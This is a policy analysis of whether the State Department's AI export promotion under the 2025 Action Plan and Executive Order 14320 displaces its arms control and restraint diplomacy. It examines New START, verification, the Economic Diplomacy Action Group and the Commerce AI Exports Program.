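# AI export promotion and arms control at the US State Department

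## Two jobs of the State Department, and how one might displace the other

Two of the US State Department's jobs are to negotiate arms control agreements, which limit the weapons that the United States and its rivals may build or use, and to help American companies sell abroad. In July 2025 the White House made the Secretary of State responsible for a government-wide strategy to promote exports of American artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who fear what advanced AI could do want arms control officials to help negotiate limits on it. The same Secretary oversees both kinds of diplomat and the same embassies carry their messages, so it is reasonable to ask whether promoting AI exports crowds out work on limiting AI.

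### The arms control side

An Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security runs the department's arms control work, and the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation does most of the negotiating. According to a vacancy notice on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, an official doing this work plans tactics for talks with Russia, China and others, checks that American positions fit the country's nuclear policy and forces, and writes briefings for senior managers.

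New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the best-known recent product of such work. The treaty limited both countries' long-range nuclear warheads and launchers and let each side check on the other through data exchanges and on-site inspections. It expired on February 5, 2026. Later that month, American officials met a Russian delegation in Geneva and planned to meet a Chinese one the next day, hoping to start a new round of talks, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026).

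### The commercial side

The other job is called commercial diplomacy. The State Department shares it with the Department of Commerce, which has its own trade officers in many embassies. *Economic and Commercial Diplomacy* (2022), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that State Department staff provide Commerce's services where Commerce has no staff. GAO found in a separate review that the activities range from pressing foreign governments over their policies to providing market information and helping individual companies. The State Department's older page *Empowering Business and Entrepreneurship Abroad* also lists protecting intellectual property and settling trade and investment disputes.

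The State Department was promoting American business before it began promoting AI exports. In 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cabled every embassy and consulate that "helping American companies is a foreign policy priority", and Congress later wrote the cable into the findings of a law, the U.S. Code's *Championing American Business Through Diplomacy*. *Diplomacy Meets Deal Making* (2026), a memo from the law firm WilmerHale, describes draft legislation for a new Bureau of Commercial Diplomacy. The Secretary of State also chairs the Economic Diplomacy Action Group (EDAG), an interagency body that coordinates loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance for exports, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

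### Limits on oneself and limits on others

Restraint diplomacy means negotiating limits on a technology that bind one's own country as well as others, as New START did. Export controls, which are legal limits on what companies may sell or make available abroad, restrain other countries but need not restrain the country that imposes them. For example, a control on advanced AI chips can stop a Chinese laboratory from buying them while an American laboratory buys as many as it likes. A treaty that capped the computing power used to train an AI model would limit both laboratories.

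The same officials do both jobs, so the department's organisation chart is a poor guide to the distinction. A 2019 State Department page, *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security*, lists negotiating agreements and directing export control policy among the under secretary's duties. The current under secretary, Thomas DiNanno, described an even wider mix to the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026). The arms control bureau already promotes exports. By his account, it had brought one civil nuclear cooperation agreement into force and finished negotiating five more, and he expected the resulting deals to be lucrative for American industry. The bureau had also helped rewrite drone licensing so that American makers could compete more easily.

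The department's AI security work is similarly hard to classify. A new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which also reports to DiNanno, is responsible for making American AI security the international standard and for penalizing adversaries who misuse AI systems. Both tasks concern what others do, and neither commits the United States to a limit on its own conduct.

Restraint diplomacy also includes non-binding and voluntary commitments. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, is not a binding treaty, as CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) notes. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, separates arms control proper from confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. Such measures can lower the risk of accidental escalation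 without slowing anyone's AI programme. They belong with restraint diplomacy because a government that asks a rival to report its accidents has to report its own, though a country that agrees to nothing else gives up very little.

### Why some AI safety advocates want the arms controllers

From 2021, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose small company Gladstone AI briefs the government, kept hearing from officials that the risks of AI were significant but were another team's responsibility. TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* reports that late that year they found a team willing to address those risks in the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, which already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The bureau put a study out to tender, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. Its report urged Congress to outlaw training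 models with more than a set amount of computing power. The first page carried a notice that the recommendations were not the department's views.

Others have argued for involving arms control experts more than for involving the office itself. Jones's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* (2025), a commentary for the European Leadership Network, argues that nuclear policy experts know how to manage escalation and build norms between competitors, and should bring that experience to AI. Fujimoto and Benz's *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a paper at a leading machine learning conference, calls for joint research between AI researchers and experts in arms control diplomacy. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda and his co-author, James McKeon, say the two communities should talk more. 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI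 policy in the US government* names the State Department as a place to work on AI diplomacy and international coordination.

The main appeal of bringing arms control experience to AI is verification. An agreement to limit AI is worth little if neither side can tell whether the other is keeping it, and nuclear negotiators have faced that problem for decades. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but permitted another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told them apart by their neutron signatures. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that checking an AI treaty might be no harder than checking nuclear ones if the rules concern hardware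 such as chips and preparation starts early. Scher and Thiergart (2024) add in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that much of the ideal technology does not exist yet, but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace it. Inspectors get that access only when governments negotiate it, which is a reason to involve diplomats.

Arms controllers are also in the habit of thinking that enemies can both gain from a limit, because war is not a zero-sum game. Fujimoto and Benz trace this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. It is more or less the premise of an arms control negotiator's job, but a trade officer can have a successful career without ever needing it.

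There are several reasons to doubt that the alliance would work. Arms control works by counting and capping weapons, but AI is a general-purpose capability that this machinery wasn't designed for, according to an analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy. Fujimoto and Benz partly agree, since the neutron detector measured something physical and they know of no comparable test that would reveal a harmful AI system in advance. Arms control's record outside the nuclear field is also patchy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that nobody had used the "challenge inspections" that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification. Diplomats may also be the wrong people to send. Beijing staffed its AI talks with the Biden administration from its foreign ministry, and without engineers there was little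 of substance to discuss, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*.

Engineers and diplomats could work on these problems together. The politics is harder, because even skilled negotiators can go no further than their governments allow. Panda and McKeon judge that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have always been political. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Each figure was a judgment about how much doubt a government would tolerate. As an article in War on the Rocks observes, neither came from a seismologist. The treaty that followed left out underground tests.

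DiNanno, who heads the American arms controllers, is currently wary of mutual limits. In a speech to the Conference on Disarmament, which the American delegation circulated as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno called the expiry of New START "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint". DiNanno also described to the Senate a commitment to reassess American participation in any agreement that constrains the United States. The same speeches ask for a verifiable treaty that would cover China as well as Russia, and DiNanno wants an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons, so this wariness is not a rejection of arms control. But an AI safety advocate could persuade every career negotiator in the department and still lack the support of the person who instructs them.

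### The displacement claim

Displacement is the claim that export promotion reduces restraint diplomacy by taking its staff, attention, bargaining power or credibility. The worry is much older than AI. The Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* recounts that when President Kennedy created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in 1961, he kept it out of the State Department because the foreign service cared more about relations with individual countries. Graham (2008), in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, explained the reasoning to a Senate subcommittee. The department's primary mission is good relations. Pressing Pakistan about nuclear weapons or accusing Russia of breaking a treaty damages those relations, and the department usually favors the short-term relationship.

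Graham's best evidence is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. ACDA pushed for it almost alone, while the State Department wanted a nuclear force shared with European allies. The Clinton administration merged the agency into the department in 1999. In *Organizing for Arms Control*, Ratz (2013) concluded from case studies and interviews that the merger had weakened the government's decisions on arms control. Graham and Ratz were writing about friendly relations in general, but their argument ought to extend to exports, because the department has extra reason to stay on good terms with a government that is a large customer.

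The simplest way export promotion could displace arms control is by taking up staff time. An embassy officer who spends the week arranging meetings for a chipmaker has less time to gather support for a treaty. This should matter most in posts where State Department staff also do the Commerce Department's work. In Washington, separate offices handle the two jobs, so one would displace the other only if positions or people moved between them. The arms control side has few staff to spare. In fiscal year 2024, its under secretary had the smallest front office of the department's policy under secretaries, and the next smallest was almost 50 percent larger, according to *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* (2025), by former officials Schwartz and Wier.

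Leaders' attention is even scarcer, since there is only one Secretary. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, warned that the 2025 reorganisation would leave less time and fewer senior officials for arms control. But Secretary Marco Rubio announced the reorganisation in April 2025, three months before the AI export order, so the order cannot have caused it.

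A government can ask only so much of another at once. If American diplomats use a meeting to win a data centre contract or get a digital regulation withdrawn, they may have to postpone a request for limits on military AI. Schwartz and Wier describe a comparable concession from the final days of the Biden administration, which took three Indian nuclear entities off the export control list although India had not offered them for international inspection. They think a stronger arms control office might have prevented it.

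Finally, export promotion could weaken arms control by reducing US credibility. Other states may suspect that a country selling AI as fast as it can proposes limits mainly to protect its market, or that it will ignore those limits itself. Credibility can also fall for reasons unrelated to sales. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, found governments hesitant to commit to principles on military AI in early 2026 and blamed the Trump administration's upheaval of American relationships, without mentioning exports.

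### Three rival explanations

Graham's testimony includes some evidence against the displacement claim. The Nixon White House cut ACDA's budget by 30 percent in 1973, when the agency was still independent, after a senator attacked the arms agreements it had negotiated. Graham also blames the losses after 2001, including the American rejection of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, on a president who appointed officials with no commitment to arms control. Under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush, the most influential arms control advisers worked in the State Department, according to the Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. The administration in power seems to have mattered at least as much as whether arms control was housed in the State Department.

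The common cause explanation is that one political outlook produces both more promotion and less restraint, so neither causes the other. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that his speech was about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three months later the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have restricted chip exports. The National Institute for Public Policy treats the two events, which both came before the July order, as parts of one pivot. Also in July, the State Department eliminated its office for multilateral disarmament diplomacy without giving a reason. The Steady State (2025) suspected that the motive was a distaste for arms control and multilateralism.

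The two changes may instead have little to do with each other. The United States and Russia used New START's only extension in 2021, and the treaty would have lapsed under any export policy. Schwartz and Wier say the real barrier to arms control is that Russia and China do not want to negotiate seriously. A treaty on AI could also fail because the openness that proves one side's compliance may show the other side where to strike. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on this dilemma.

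Exports could complement restraint diplomacy rather than displace it, either by giving the United States leverage or by carrying conditions. DiNanno makes this case for the civil nuclear agreements, which commit the buyer to American standards on safety, security and nonproliferation. The Gladstone report suggested tying export licences for AI chips to on-chip technology that could reveal their use in large training runs. But a condition that binds only the buyer is an export control written into a contract. A sale counts as a gain for restraint diplomacy only if it helps produce a limit that the United States accepts too.

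### What each explanation predicts

| | Which change came first | Who got the work | What the United States traded | Limits in the export terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Promotion grows, then restraint shrinks | Staff or leaders move from restraint to sales | A proposed limit, given up to win a sale | None, or weaker ones than officials had sought |
| Common cause | Both follow a change of leadership, in either order | Appointees who favour promotion and distrust limits | Nothing, since no one in charge wanted limits | None that bind the United States |
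| Independence | No regular order | Each side keeps its own staff | Nothing | Whatever law and commerce require |
| Complementarity | Promotion grows, then new limits appear | Arms control officials help to write the terms | Access to American AI, in return for accepting limits | Monitoring or limits on use, ideally mutual |

Timing is most useful for ruling out displacement. If restraint diplomacy shrank before the export drive began, the drive did not displace it. If it shrank afterward, that is much weaker evidence of displacement, because a new administration could make both changes for the same reason, months apart.

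Displacement and common cause are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both would lead to more selling and fewer limits. Only displacement requires that somebody in the government wanted a limit, had some chance of getting it, and gave way to a sale or to the people working on one. Such bargains tend to leave traces, such as a clause that disappears between drafts or an official who complains afterwards. A loss of attention, such as a meeting that the Secretary never held, may leave no record at all.

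## What the 2025 AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14320 told the department to do

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration issued two documents on selling American AI abroad. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends policies for the whole government but has no legal force of its own. *Executive Order 14320* (2025) is a presidential instruction that federal agencies must carry out as far as the law and their budgets allow. If the administration meant export promotion to replace work on limiting AI, there should be some sign of it in one of these documents.

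### The State Department in the Action Plan

The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio. Rubio signed as national security adviser but was also Secretary of State, so he was recommending work for his own department.

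Four of the 16 recommended actions in the international part name the State Department, and one of those four concerns exports. The Commerce Department was to gather proposals from groups of companies for full-stack packages, which cover every layer of AI from chips to applications. Once Commerce had picked the best, the State Department and several financing agencies would help close deals that met "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The plan does not list those requirements. The White House justified the effort by arguing that countries unable to buy American AI would turn to America's rivals and come to depend on them.

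Another action concerns international bodies that discuss AI, such as the United Nations, the G7 and the International Telecommunication Union. The White House complained that too many of their proposals involved burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct, or were influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce Departments to use American influence there to argue for approaches that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

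The remaining two actions are meant to keep technology away from adversaries. State and Commerce were to work on measures to protect it, including in universities and basic research, and to start new diplomatic campaigns where necessary. The State Department was also to lead a "technology diplomacy strategic plan" to persuade allies to adopt export controls that match America's. Without matching controls, allied companies could sell adversaries technology that American companies are barred from selling them. For allies that would not cooperate, the White House suggested tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

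None of this would limit what the United States builds or uses, so it is not restraint diplomacy. A nearby recommendation, which names no agency, is to agree on controls among small groups of countries and avoid relying only on "multilateral treaty bodies". That makes sense for export controls, since a body that includes China is unlikely to approve controls aimed at China, but it would be a poor way to negotiate a limit on AI that China was supposed to accept.

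The plan warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new dangers in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It assigns testing for those dangers to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, working with other agencies that have relevant expertise. The State Department's nonproliferation staff, who commissioned the Gladstone report, have such expertise and could take part, but the plan doesn't require anyone to include them. The biosecurity section calls it "essential" to work with allies on screening for people trying to make dangerous pathogens, but none of its three recommended actions assigns that work to diplomats.

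This was hardly a loss for the State Department, since testing AI models is technical work and the department had no laboratory for it. But the plan also did not instruct any diplomats to negotiate about these dangers.

### Commerce picks the packages

The order turned the first of these recommendations into a programme. The White House gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the White House science office. Commerce would then invite proposals from groups of companies. Each proposal had to include:

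- computer hardware, cloud services and networking;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- measures to keep the models and systems secure;
- applications for particular uses, such as education or health care.

The companies also had to name the countries they wanted to sell to, explain who would build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help they wanted. Kratsios explained the bundling at a public event, according to *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS. He said foreign governments, especially in poorer countries, found it hard to navigate the American industry's many products, while Chinese companies sold simple, ready-to-use packages.

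The State, Defense and Energy Departments and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advise Commerce on which proposals to accept, and Commerce makes the final choice. An arms control official could use the State Department's advisory role to ask that an export package exclude certain military uses, but Commerce could select the package anyway.

Most of the State Department's own authority applies after that choice. Section 4 of the order puts the EDAG, the Secretary of State's interagency group, in charge of coordinating federal financing for the chosen packages. It also gives the Secretary six duties to perform in consultation with the group.

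### The six duties

1. **Write and carry out one federal strategy for exporting American AI technologies and standards.** Officials in Washington would settle with other agencies which countries matter most, then send instructions to the embassies there.
2. **Bring together technical, financial and diplomatic help to speed up the chosen packages.** A diplomat might introduce a foreign energy minister to an American lender and a chipmaker, and keep calling all three until the deal closed.
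3. **Coordinate American participation in international initiatives and partnerships with individual countries "for AI deployment and export promotion".** Here a diplomat would negotiate the wording of a summit statement or a memorandum with another government.
4. **Help partner countries to develop "pro innovation" regulation, data policy and infrastructure that suit American AI systems.** An embassy officer might comment on a draft AI law or arrange for American experts to advise a regulator.
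5. **Study the barriers that American products face abroad, including technical rules and regulations.** Much of this is reading draft regulations and reporting which ones would hurt American sellers.
6. **Work with the Small Business Administration to encourage investment in small American companies that develop AI or make its hardware.** This is mainly domestic work, and a diplomat would have little to do with it beyond passing on news of foreign demand.

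Most of the list is ordinary commercial diplomacy applied to a new product. IAPS expected diplomats to help where foreign rules on data privacy or investment hindered a sale. Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) mentions intellectual property and data localization (requiring companies to keep data inside the country).

Some obstacles are political and have little to do with any particular rule. The French government put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, then switched to a domestic supplier after years of controversy over whether Washington could access the data. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reports that by July 2026 Rubio was sending diplomats worldwide talking points for rebutting fears of an American "kill switch". Those fears had grown after the administration tried to control AI companies' models.

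This work falls mostly to economic officers, who were already busy. CSIS's *A New Organizational Paradigm for Economic Statecraft at the U.S. State Department*, a think tank report based on more than 50 interviews, describes them as generalists who lack training in project finance and in technical fields such as digital infrastructure. In small and medium-sized embassies, they may be the only people looking for commercial deals. AI export work would therefore probably first crowd out other economic work, such as deals on energy and critical minerals, rather than arms control.

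### The two duties closest to arms control

The third and fourth duties cover subjects on which an advocate of limits might also want the State Department's help.

The wording of the third duty is slightly ambiguous. If the phrase "for AI deployment and export promotion" describes only the partnerships with individual countries, the Secretary would coordinate American participation in multilateral AI initiatives of every kind. If it also describes the multilateral initiatives, the duty covers only those meant to spread the use of AI. The narrower reading is more natural, because the duty appears in a section titled "Mobilization of Federal Financing Tools", where negotiations on autonomous weapons would be out of place.

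Even on the narrow reading, the two subjects are hard to separate in practice. At a G7 meeting, governments may spend the morning discussing how to get small businesses to use AI and the afternoon discussing how to report serious accidents. One delegation attends both discussions with one set of instructions. If export officials write those instructions, they have a reason to object to anything that might make American products harder to sell, and the Action Plan's criticism of burdensome regulation would support their objections. Arms control officials could write different instructions, but neither document requires anyone to ask them to.

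The fourth duty raises a different problem because the order does not define "pro innovation". Its only test is whether conditions are "conducive to the deployment of American AI systems". If a partner country drafted a law requiring developers to test powerful models before release, the fifth duty would require an American diplomat to examine the law as a possible trade barrier, and the fourth might lead the diplomat to encourage that government to soften it.

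Softening such a law would harm US restraint diplomacy only indirectly, because another country's domestic law is not a mutual limit. A government that had just dropped a testing requirement at the US government's request would have little reason to support the same requirement in an international agreement.

The duty can also be read more favourably. Buyers want to know that a system is safe, so a clear testing rule can make a hospital or a bank more willing to buy. The order's opening section also calls for the world to adopt American "governance models" along with American technology. If the United States had strict rules for its own developers, a diplomat could promote those rules under the order. The duty's effect on restraint therefore depends a good deal on American domestic policy, where the administration's priority in July 2025 was removing regulation.

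The State Department also had to take on this advisory work while absorbing the foreign aid responsibilities of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which closed in 2025. CSIS notes that USAID used to provide most American technical help to foreign regulators, and thinks the department may struggle to manage the responsibilities it inherited.

### A commercial role older than the order

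Congress required the president to create the EDAG in the Championing American Business Through Diplomacy Act of 2019, which Rubio co-sponsored as a senator. The U.S. Code section *Whole-of-government coordination and consultation to support United States economic and business interests* gives the Secretary of State "primary responsibility" for coordinating the government's support for American business abroad. The Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative are the group's vice-chairs.

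The same law requires every ambassador to designate someone to hear companies' recommendations, including about trade barriers. Embassies must also include written comments from local American businesses in the trade section of the plans they send to Washington. An officer who spends time on a chipmaker's complaint about a foreign regulation is therefore doing work that Congress asked for six years before the AI order.

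President Biden set the group up four and a half years after the law passed, in the White House's *Memorandum on the Establishment of the Economic Diplomacy Action Group* (2024). The two parties evidently did not disagree much on this subject, since Biden's memorandum calls support for American business abroad a foreign policy priority, just as Pompeo's 2018 cable did. The memorandum also repeats the cable's sentence about "broad-based, responsible, and sustainable economic growth", which the U.S. Code quotes, with small changes that include adding the word "inclusive".

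Trump's order did change the group's purpose. The 2019 law is largely about helping developing countries to trade, known as trade capacity building, and the group's main assignment was a joint plan for such programmes. The order gave it a particular American industry to finance. It also let the Small Business Administration and the White House science office appoint members to the group, until then drawn from departments and agencies concerned with trade, finance, agriculture and aid. The law, Biden's memorandum and Trump's order all omit the Defense and Energy Departments from the list of members, though Commerce must consult both about the packages. If any member raises the military uses of an export, it will probably have to be the State Department.

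Biden's State Department launched the Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, and 16 months later Biden gave the same department a new committee for promoting exports. This is some evidence that commercial diplomacy and restraint diplomacy can coexist, but it is weak. The committee never met while Biden was president, so his administration did not really test whether the two jobs compete. Rubio led the committee's first meeting on July 15, 2026, according to ANI's *Rubio Launches Economic Diplomacy Action Group to Boost US Jobs and Investment* (2026).

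### The financing tools

The order tells members of the group to use the federal financing available to them "to the maximum extent permitted by law". It cites three existing laws, each for a different agency.

| Agency | What it can offer | Capacity around the time of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Export-Import Bank | Direct loans and loan guarantees | $135 billion limit, of which $34.1 billion was in use |
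| US International Development Finance Corporation | Equity investments, co-financing, political risk insurance and credit guarantees | $60 billion limit, of which only $11 billion was available |
| US Trade and Development Agency | Technical assistance and feasibility studies | No figure in the order |

The amounts come from IAPS, whose analysts thought that the two lenders would not greatly increase the financing available to American companies even if they devoted everything to AI. The money could still change some companies' decisions, for instance by making it worthwhile to build in a poorer country they would otherwise have skipped. Political risk insurance, which can compensate an investor if a foreign government seizes a project, would be useful in the same places. IAPS suspected that the most valuable help might be faster export licences for countries where American law requires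 them.

The Secretary of State commands none of these agencies. As chair, Rubio can ask the Export-Import Bank to support a package, but the bank makes the loan. According to CSIS, when one office has the strategy and others have the resources, usually "coordination becomes advisory and execution becomes voluntary". This limits what the State Department can do for exporters. It also limits any attempt to use the loans to press for restraint, because an arms control official would have to persuade the department's leaders and then a lender with its own rules.

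### Testing the texts for displacement

Neither document takes duties away from arms control officials, and neither mentions the Under Secretary for Arms Control, the Political Declaration, or the office for multilateral disarmament that the State Department eliminated in July 2025. The order contains a standard clause preserving each department's legal authority, so arms control officials kept whatever power to negotiate they had before it was signed on July 23. The clause does not protect their staff or the amount of time the Secretary gives to their work.

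The order does not contain the words "safety" or "military", and it uses "risk" only in the phrase "political risk insurance". It does require every package to include measures to protect its models and systems, and to comply with export controls and the rules on who may receive American technology. Those rules may keep out some dangerous buyers. But companies propose the security measures themselves, and the order does not address what an approved buyer's army may do with the AI.

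The Action Plan has more on this subject, though little of it involves diplomacy. The White House urged the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively while making sure it was secure and reliable, and recommended that the Defense Department keep refining its framework for responsible AI. Such a framework is a limit the United States sets for itself and can change whenever it likes. The plan does not recommend asking other countries to accept a similar one.

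IAPS did see one way the exports could make AI safer, because American chips abroad are much less likely to be diverted or used harmfully if they run only American models for purposes agreed in advance. Just Security later recommended making federal support conditional on verifying customers, protecting against cyberattacks and preventing chip smuggling. These conditions would all apply to the buyer or the seller rather than the American government.

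These omissions do not prove displacement, because a published text cannot show whether anyone argued for a mutual limit and lost. The common cause explanation fits at least as well, since officials who already preferred promotion could have left limits out without an export programme. Before the plan appeared, Trump had withdrawn Biden's chip rule and announced large AI deals with Gulf states (CNAS, 2025).

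The documents might still take up arms controllers' time through work on export controls. The under secretary who oversees arms control has also directed export control policy, so the officials who would otherwise prepare negotiations on AI will probably do part of the work of aligning allies' controls. If those officials are short of time in a few years, the effort to deny chips to China may be a bigger reason than the effort to sell them to other countries.

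How much time the export work takes depends on funding. The order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning funds that Congress has voted, and it creates no new posts at the State Department. An unfunded assignment can harm other work by taking its staff, or it can go undone. The order gave Commerce a deadline for setting up its programme but set none for any of the Secretary of State's six duties, and almost a year passed before the EDAG met. Officials may well have worked on AI exports in other ways during that year, but chairing the EDAG cannot have taken Rubio away from arms control before the group began meeting.

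## The American AI Exports Program: from call for proposals to 33 packages

Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program on October 21, 2025, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. That was the last day of its 90-day deadline. The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, runs the programme. Companies could not apply at launch, because Commerce first wanted comments on how the programme should work. In November it extended the comment period at industry's request, according to the International Trade Administration's list of *Press Releases* (2025).

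Think tanks had different concerns about the program. Omaar (2025), in *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, asked Commerce to make clear that it would help companies sell AI abroad and not become a gatekeeper for AI exports. CNAS (2025) was more concerned about waste, and wanted public money to go to strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver by itself.

Commerce announced a call for proposals on March 16, 2026 (International Trade Administration, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). By then, Axios reported, delays and occasional confusion had troubled the rollout (*Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase*, 2026). Companies could apply from April 1 to June 30, and they submitted 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026).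 David Fogel, the assistant secretary of commerce in charge of trade officers abroad, told Congress that this was probably three times the department's internal estimate (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026).

On November 16 Commerce designated the first 33 packages. Nineteen companies lead them, and several lead more than one, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Commerce had meant to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, so even the last applicants could have expected an answer around September. The other applicants may still be selected, since Commerce described these 33 as a first group and lets unsuccessful companies revise and resubmit their proposals.

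The administration now calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), so the programme is now officially the American SI Exports Program. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) page now describes the office that receives proposals.

### What a package must contain

Each package comes from a consortium, a team of companies that can together supply all five layers of the AI stack, from chips to applications. Commerce calls the teams in the first round "pre-set" because they form before they have a customer. A foreign buyer can still choose only some of the layers. The detailed rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), and most of them concern nationality:

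- **The leader.** One American company, the "anchor member", submits the proposal and answers for it. An American subsidiary of a foreign company cannot do this.
- **The hardware.** Commerce presumes that the hardware is American enough if US manufacturing accounts for at least 51 percent of its value.
- **The models.** Americans must own at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. A foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download, can qualify if a suitable American company installs and supports it.
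- **Countries of concern.** No member or subcontractor may come from one of these countries, a legal category that includes China.

Commerce can make an exception for a "national champion", a foreign company that supplies the main hardware or the models in a package for its own country. For example, a package for France could use a French company's models under this exception, but a package for Germany could not.

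Commerce also requires the anchor member to describe how the consortium will protect data, software and models, and which American cybersecurity standards the protections meet. Comparable standards that suit the buyer's country are also acceptable. The proposal must identify anything that export controls might cover, give the likely uses and users if the companies know them, and describe how the consortium will comply.

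These rules are meant to prevent theft of the AI and tampering with it, and to keep it from buyers whom American law excludes. They do not address harm a model might cause when a legitimate customer uses it. Neither the eligibility rules nor the selection criteria for packages require testing a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a pathogen, before American officials offer it to foreign governments.

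The call for proposals also sets no specific limit on military use. Commerce lists "defense" as an example application, along with education and agriculture. Export law may still block a sale to a particular army, and Commerce considers end uses and end users when it judges a proposal. But under the call, a consortium could offer an allied army software for selecting targets without promising that a person would approve each target.

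The terms fit the independence explanation best, because ordinary cybersecurity and export law explain nearly all of them. They would support the displacement claim if an official had asked for safety tests or military limits and Commerce had left those out to please the sellers. As with the executive order, we can't tell from the published text whether this happened.

### How Commerce chooses, and what the winners get

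The Secretary of Commerce designates a package after finding that it is in the national interest. Commerce considers whether the proposal follows the rules and advances the executive order's goals, what risks it poses to national security, and how good its cybersecurity is. It does not use a fixed scoring formula. Commerce promises to designate every proposal it finds to be in the national interest, so applicants do not compete for a limited number of places.

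A designated package goes on what Commerce calls a menu, which American officials show to foreign governments and companies. The consortium also receives at least one of the following when officials think it would serve American interests:

- introductions to foreign officials and advocacy on particular deals;
- a place at government events;
- priority review of export licence applications;
- priority referrals to federal lenders.

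Commerce does not guarantee a consortium a licence or a loan, or promise to argue for it in any particular negotiation. It can also keep supporting companies outside the programme, which partly addresses Omaar's concern about gatekeeping.

Priority licensing became more valuable on the day Commerce announced the 33 packages. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that day, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. American companies' own facilities there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A consortium that wants to equip an Indonesian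 company's data centre therefore needs a licence, and saving a few months could decide whether it wins the contract.

### One package, from proposal to buyer

Salesforce, an American company best known for software that keeps track of customers, leads one of the 33 consortia. Its package runs on the company's cloud system, Hyperforce, and uses Informatica's software to manage data. Customers get AI agents that can run on models from Salesforce or other companies (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

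Kendall Collins, who leads the bid, runs a Salesforce unit called Missionforce. Stan describes the unit as a government cloud business, while Moore (2026), in *Salesforce is expanding its Missionforce defense AI agent platform*, emphasises its military side. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Salesforce presents the export package as a way to modernise government services and business operations. The same sales team could presumably approach both foreign tax offices and defence ministries.

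Salesforce could apply without a foreign buyer, and designation did not provide one. Suppose a finance ministry now wants AI agents to answer taxpayers' questions. If Commerce has staff at the American embassy, a commercial officer can show the ministry the menu of packages and introduce it to Salesforce. If the ministry worries about American access to its citizens' tax records, the ambassador, who reports to the Secretary of State, might discuss this with the finance minister.

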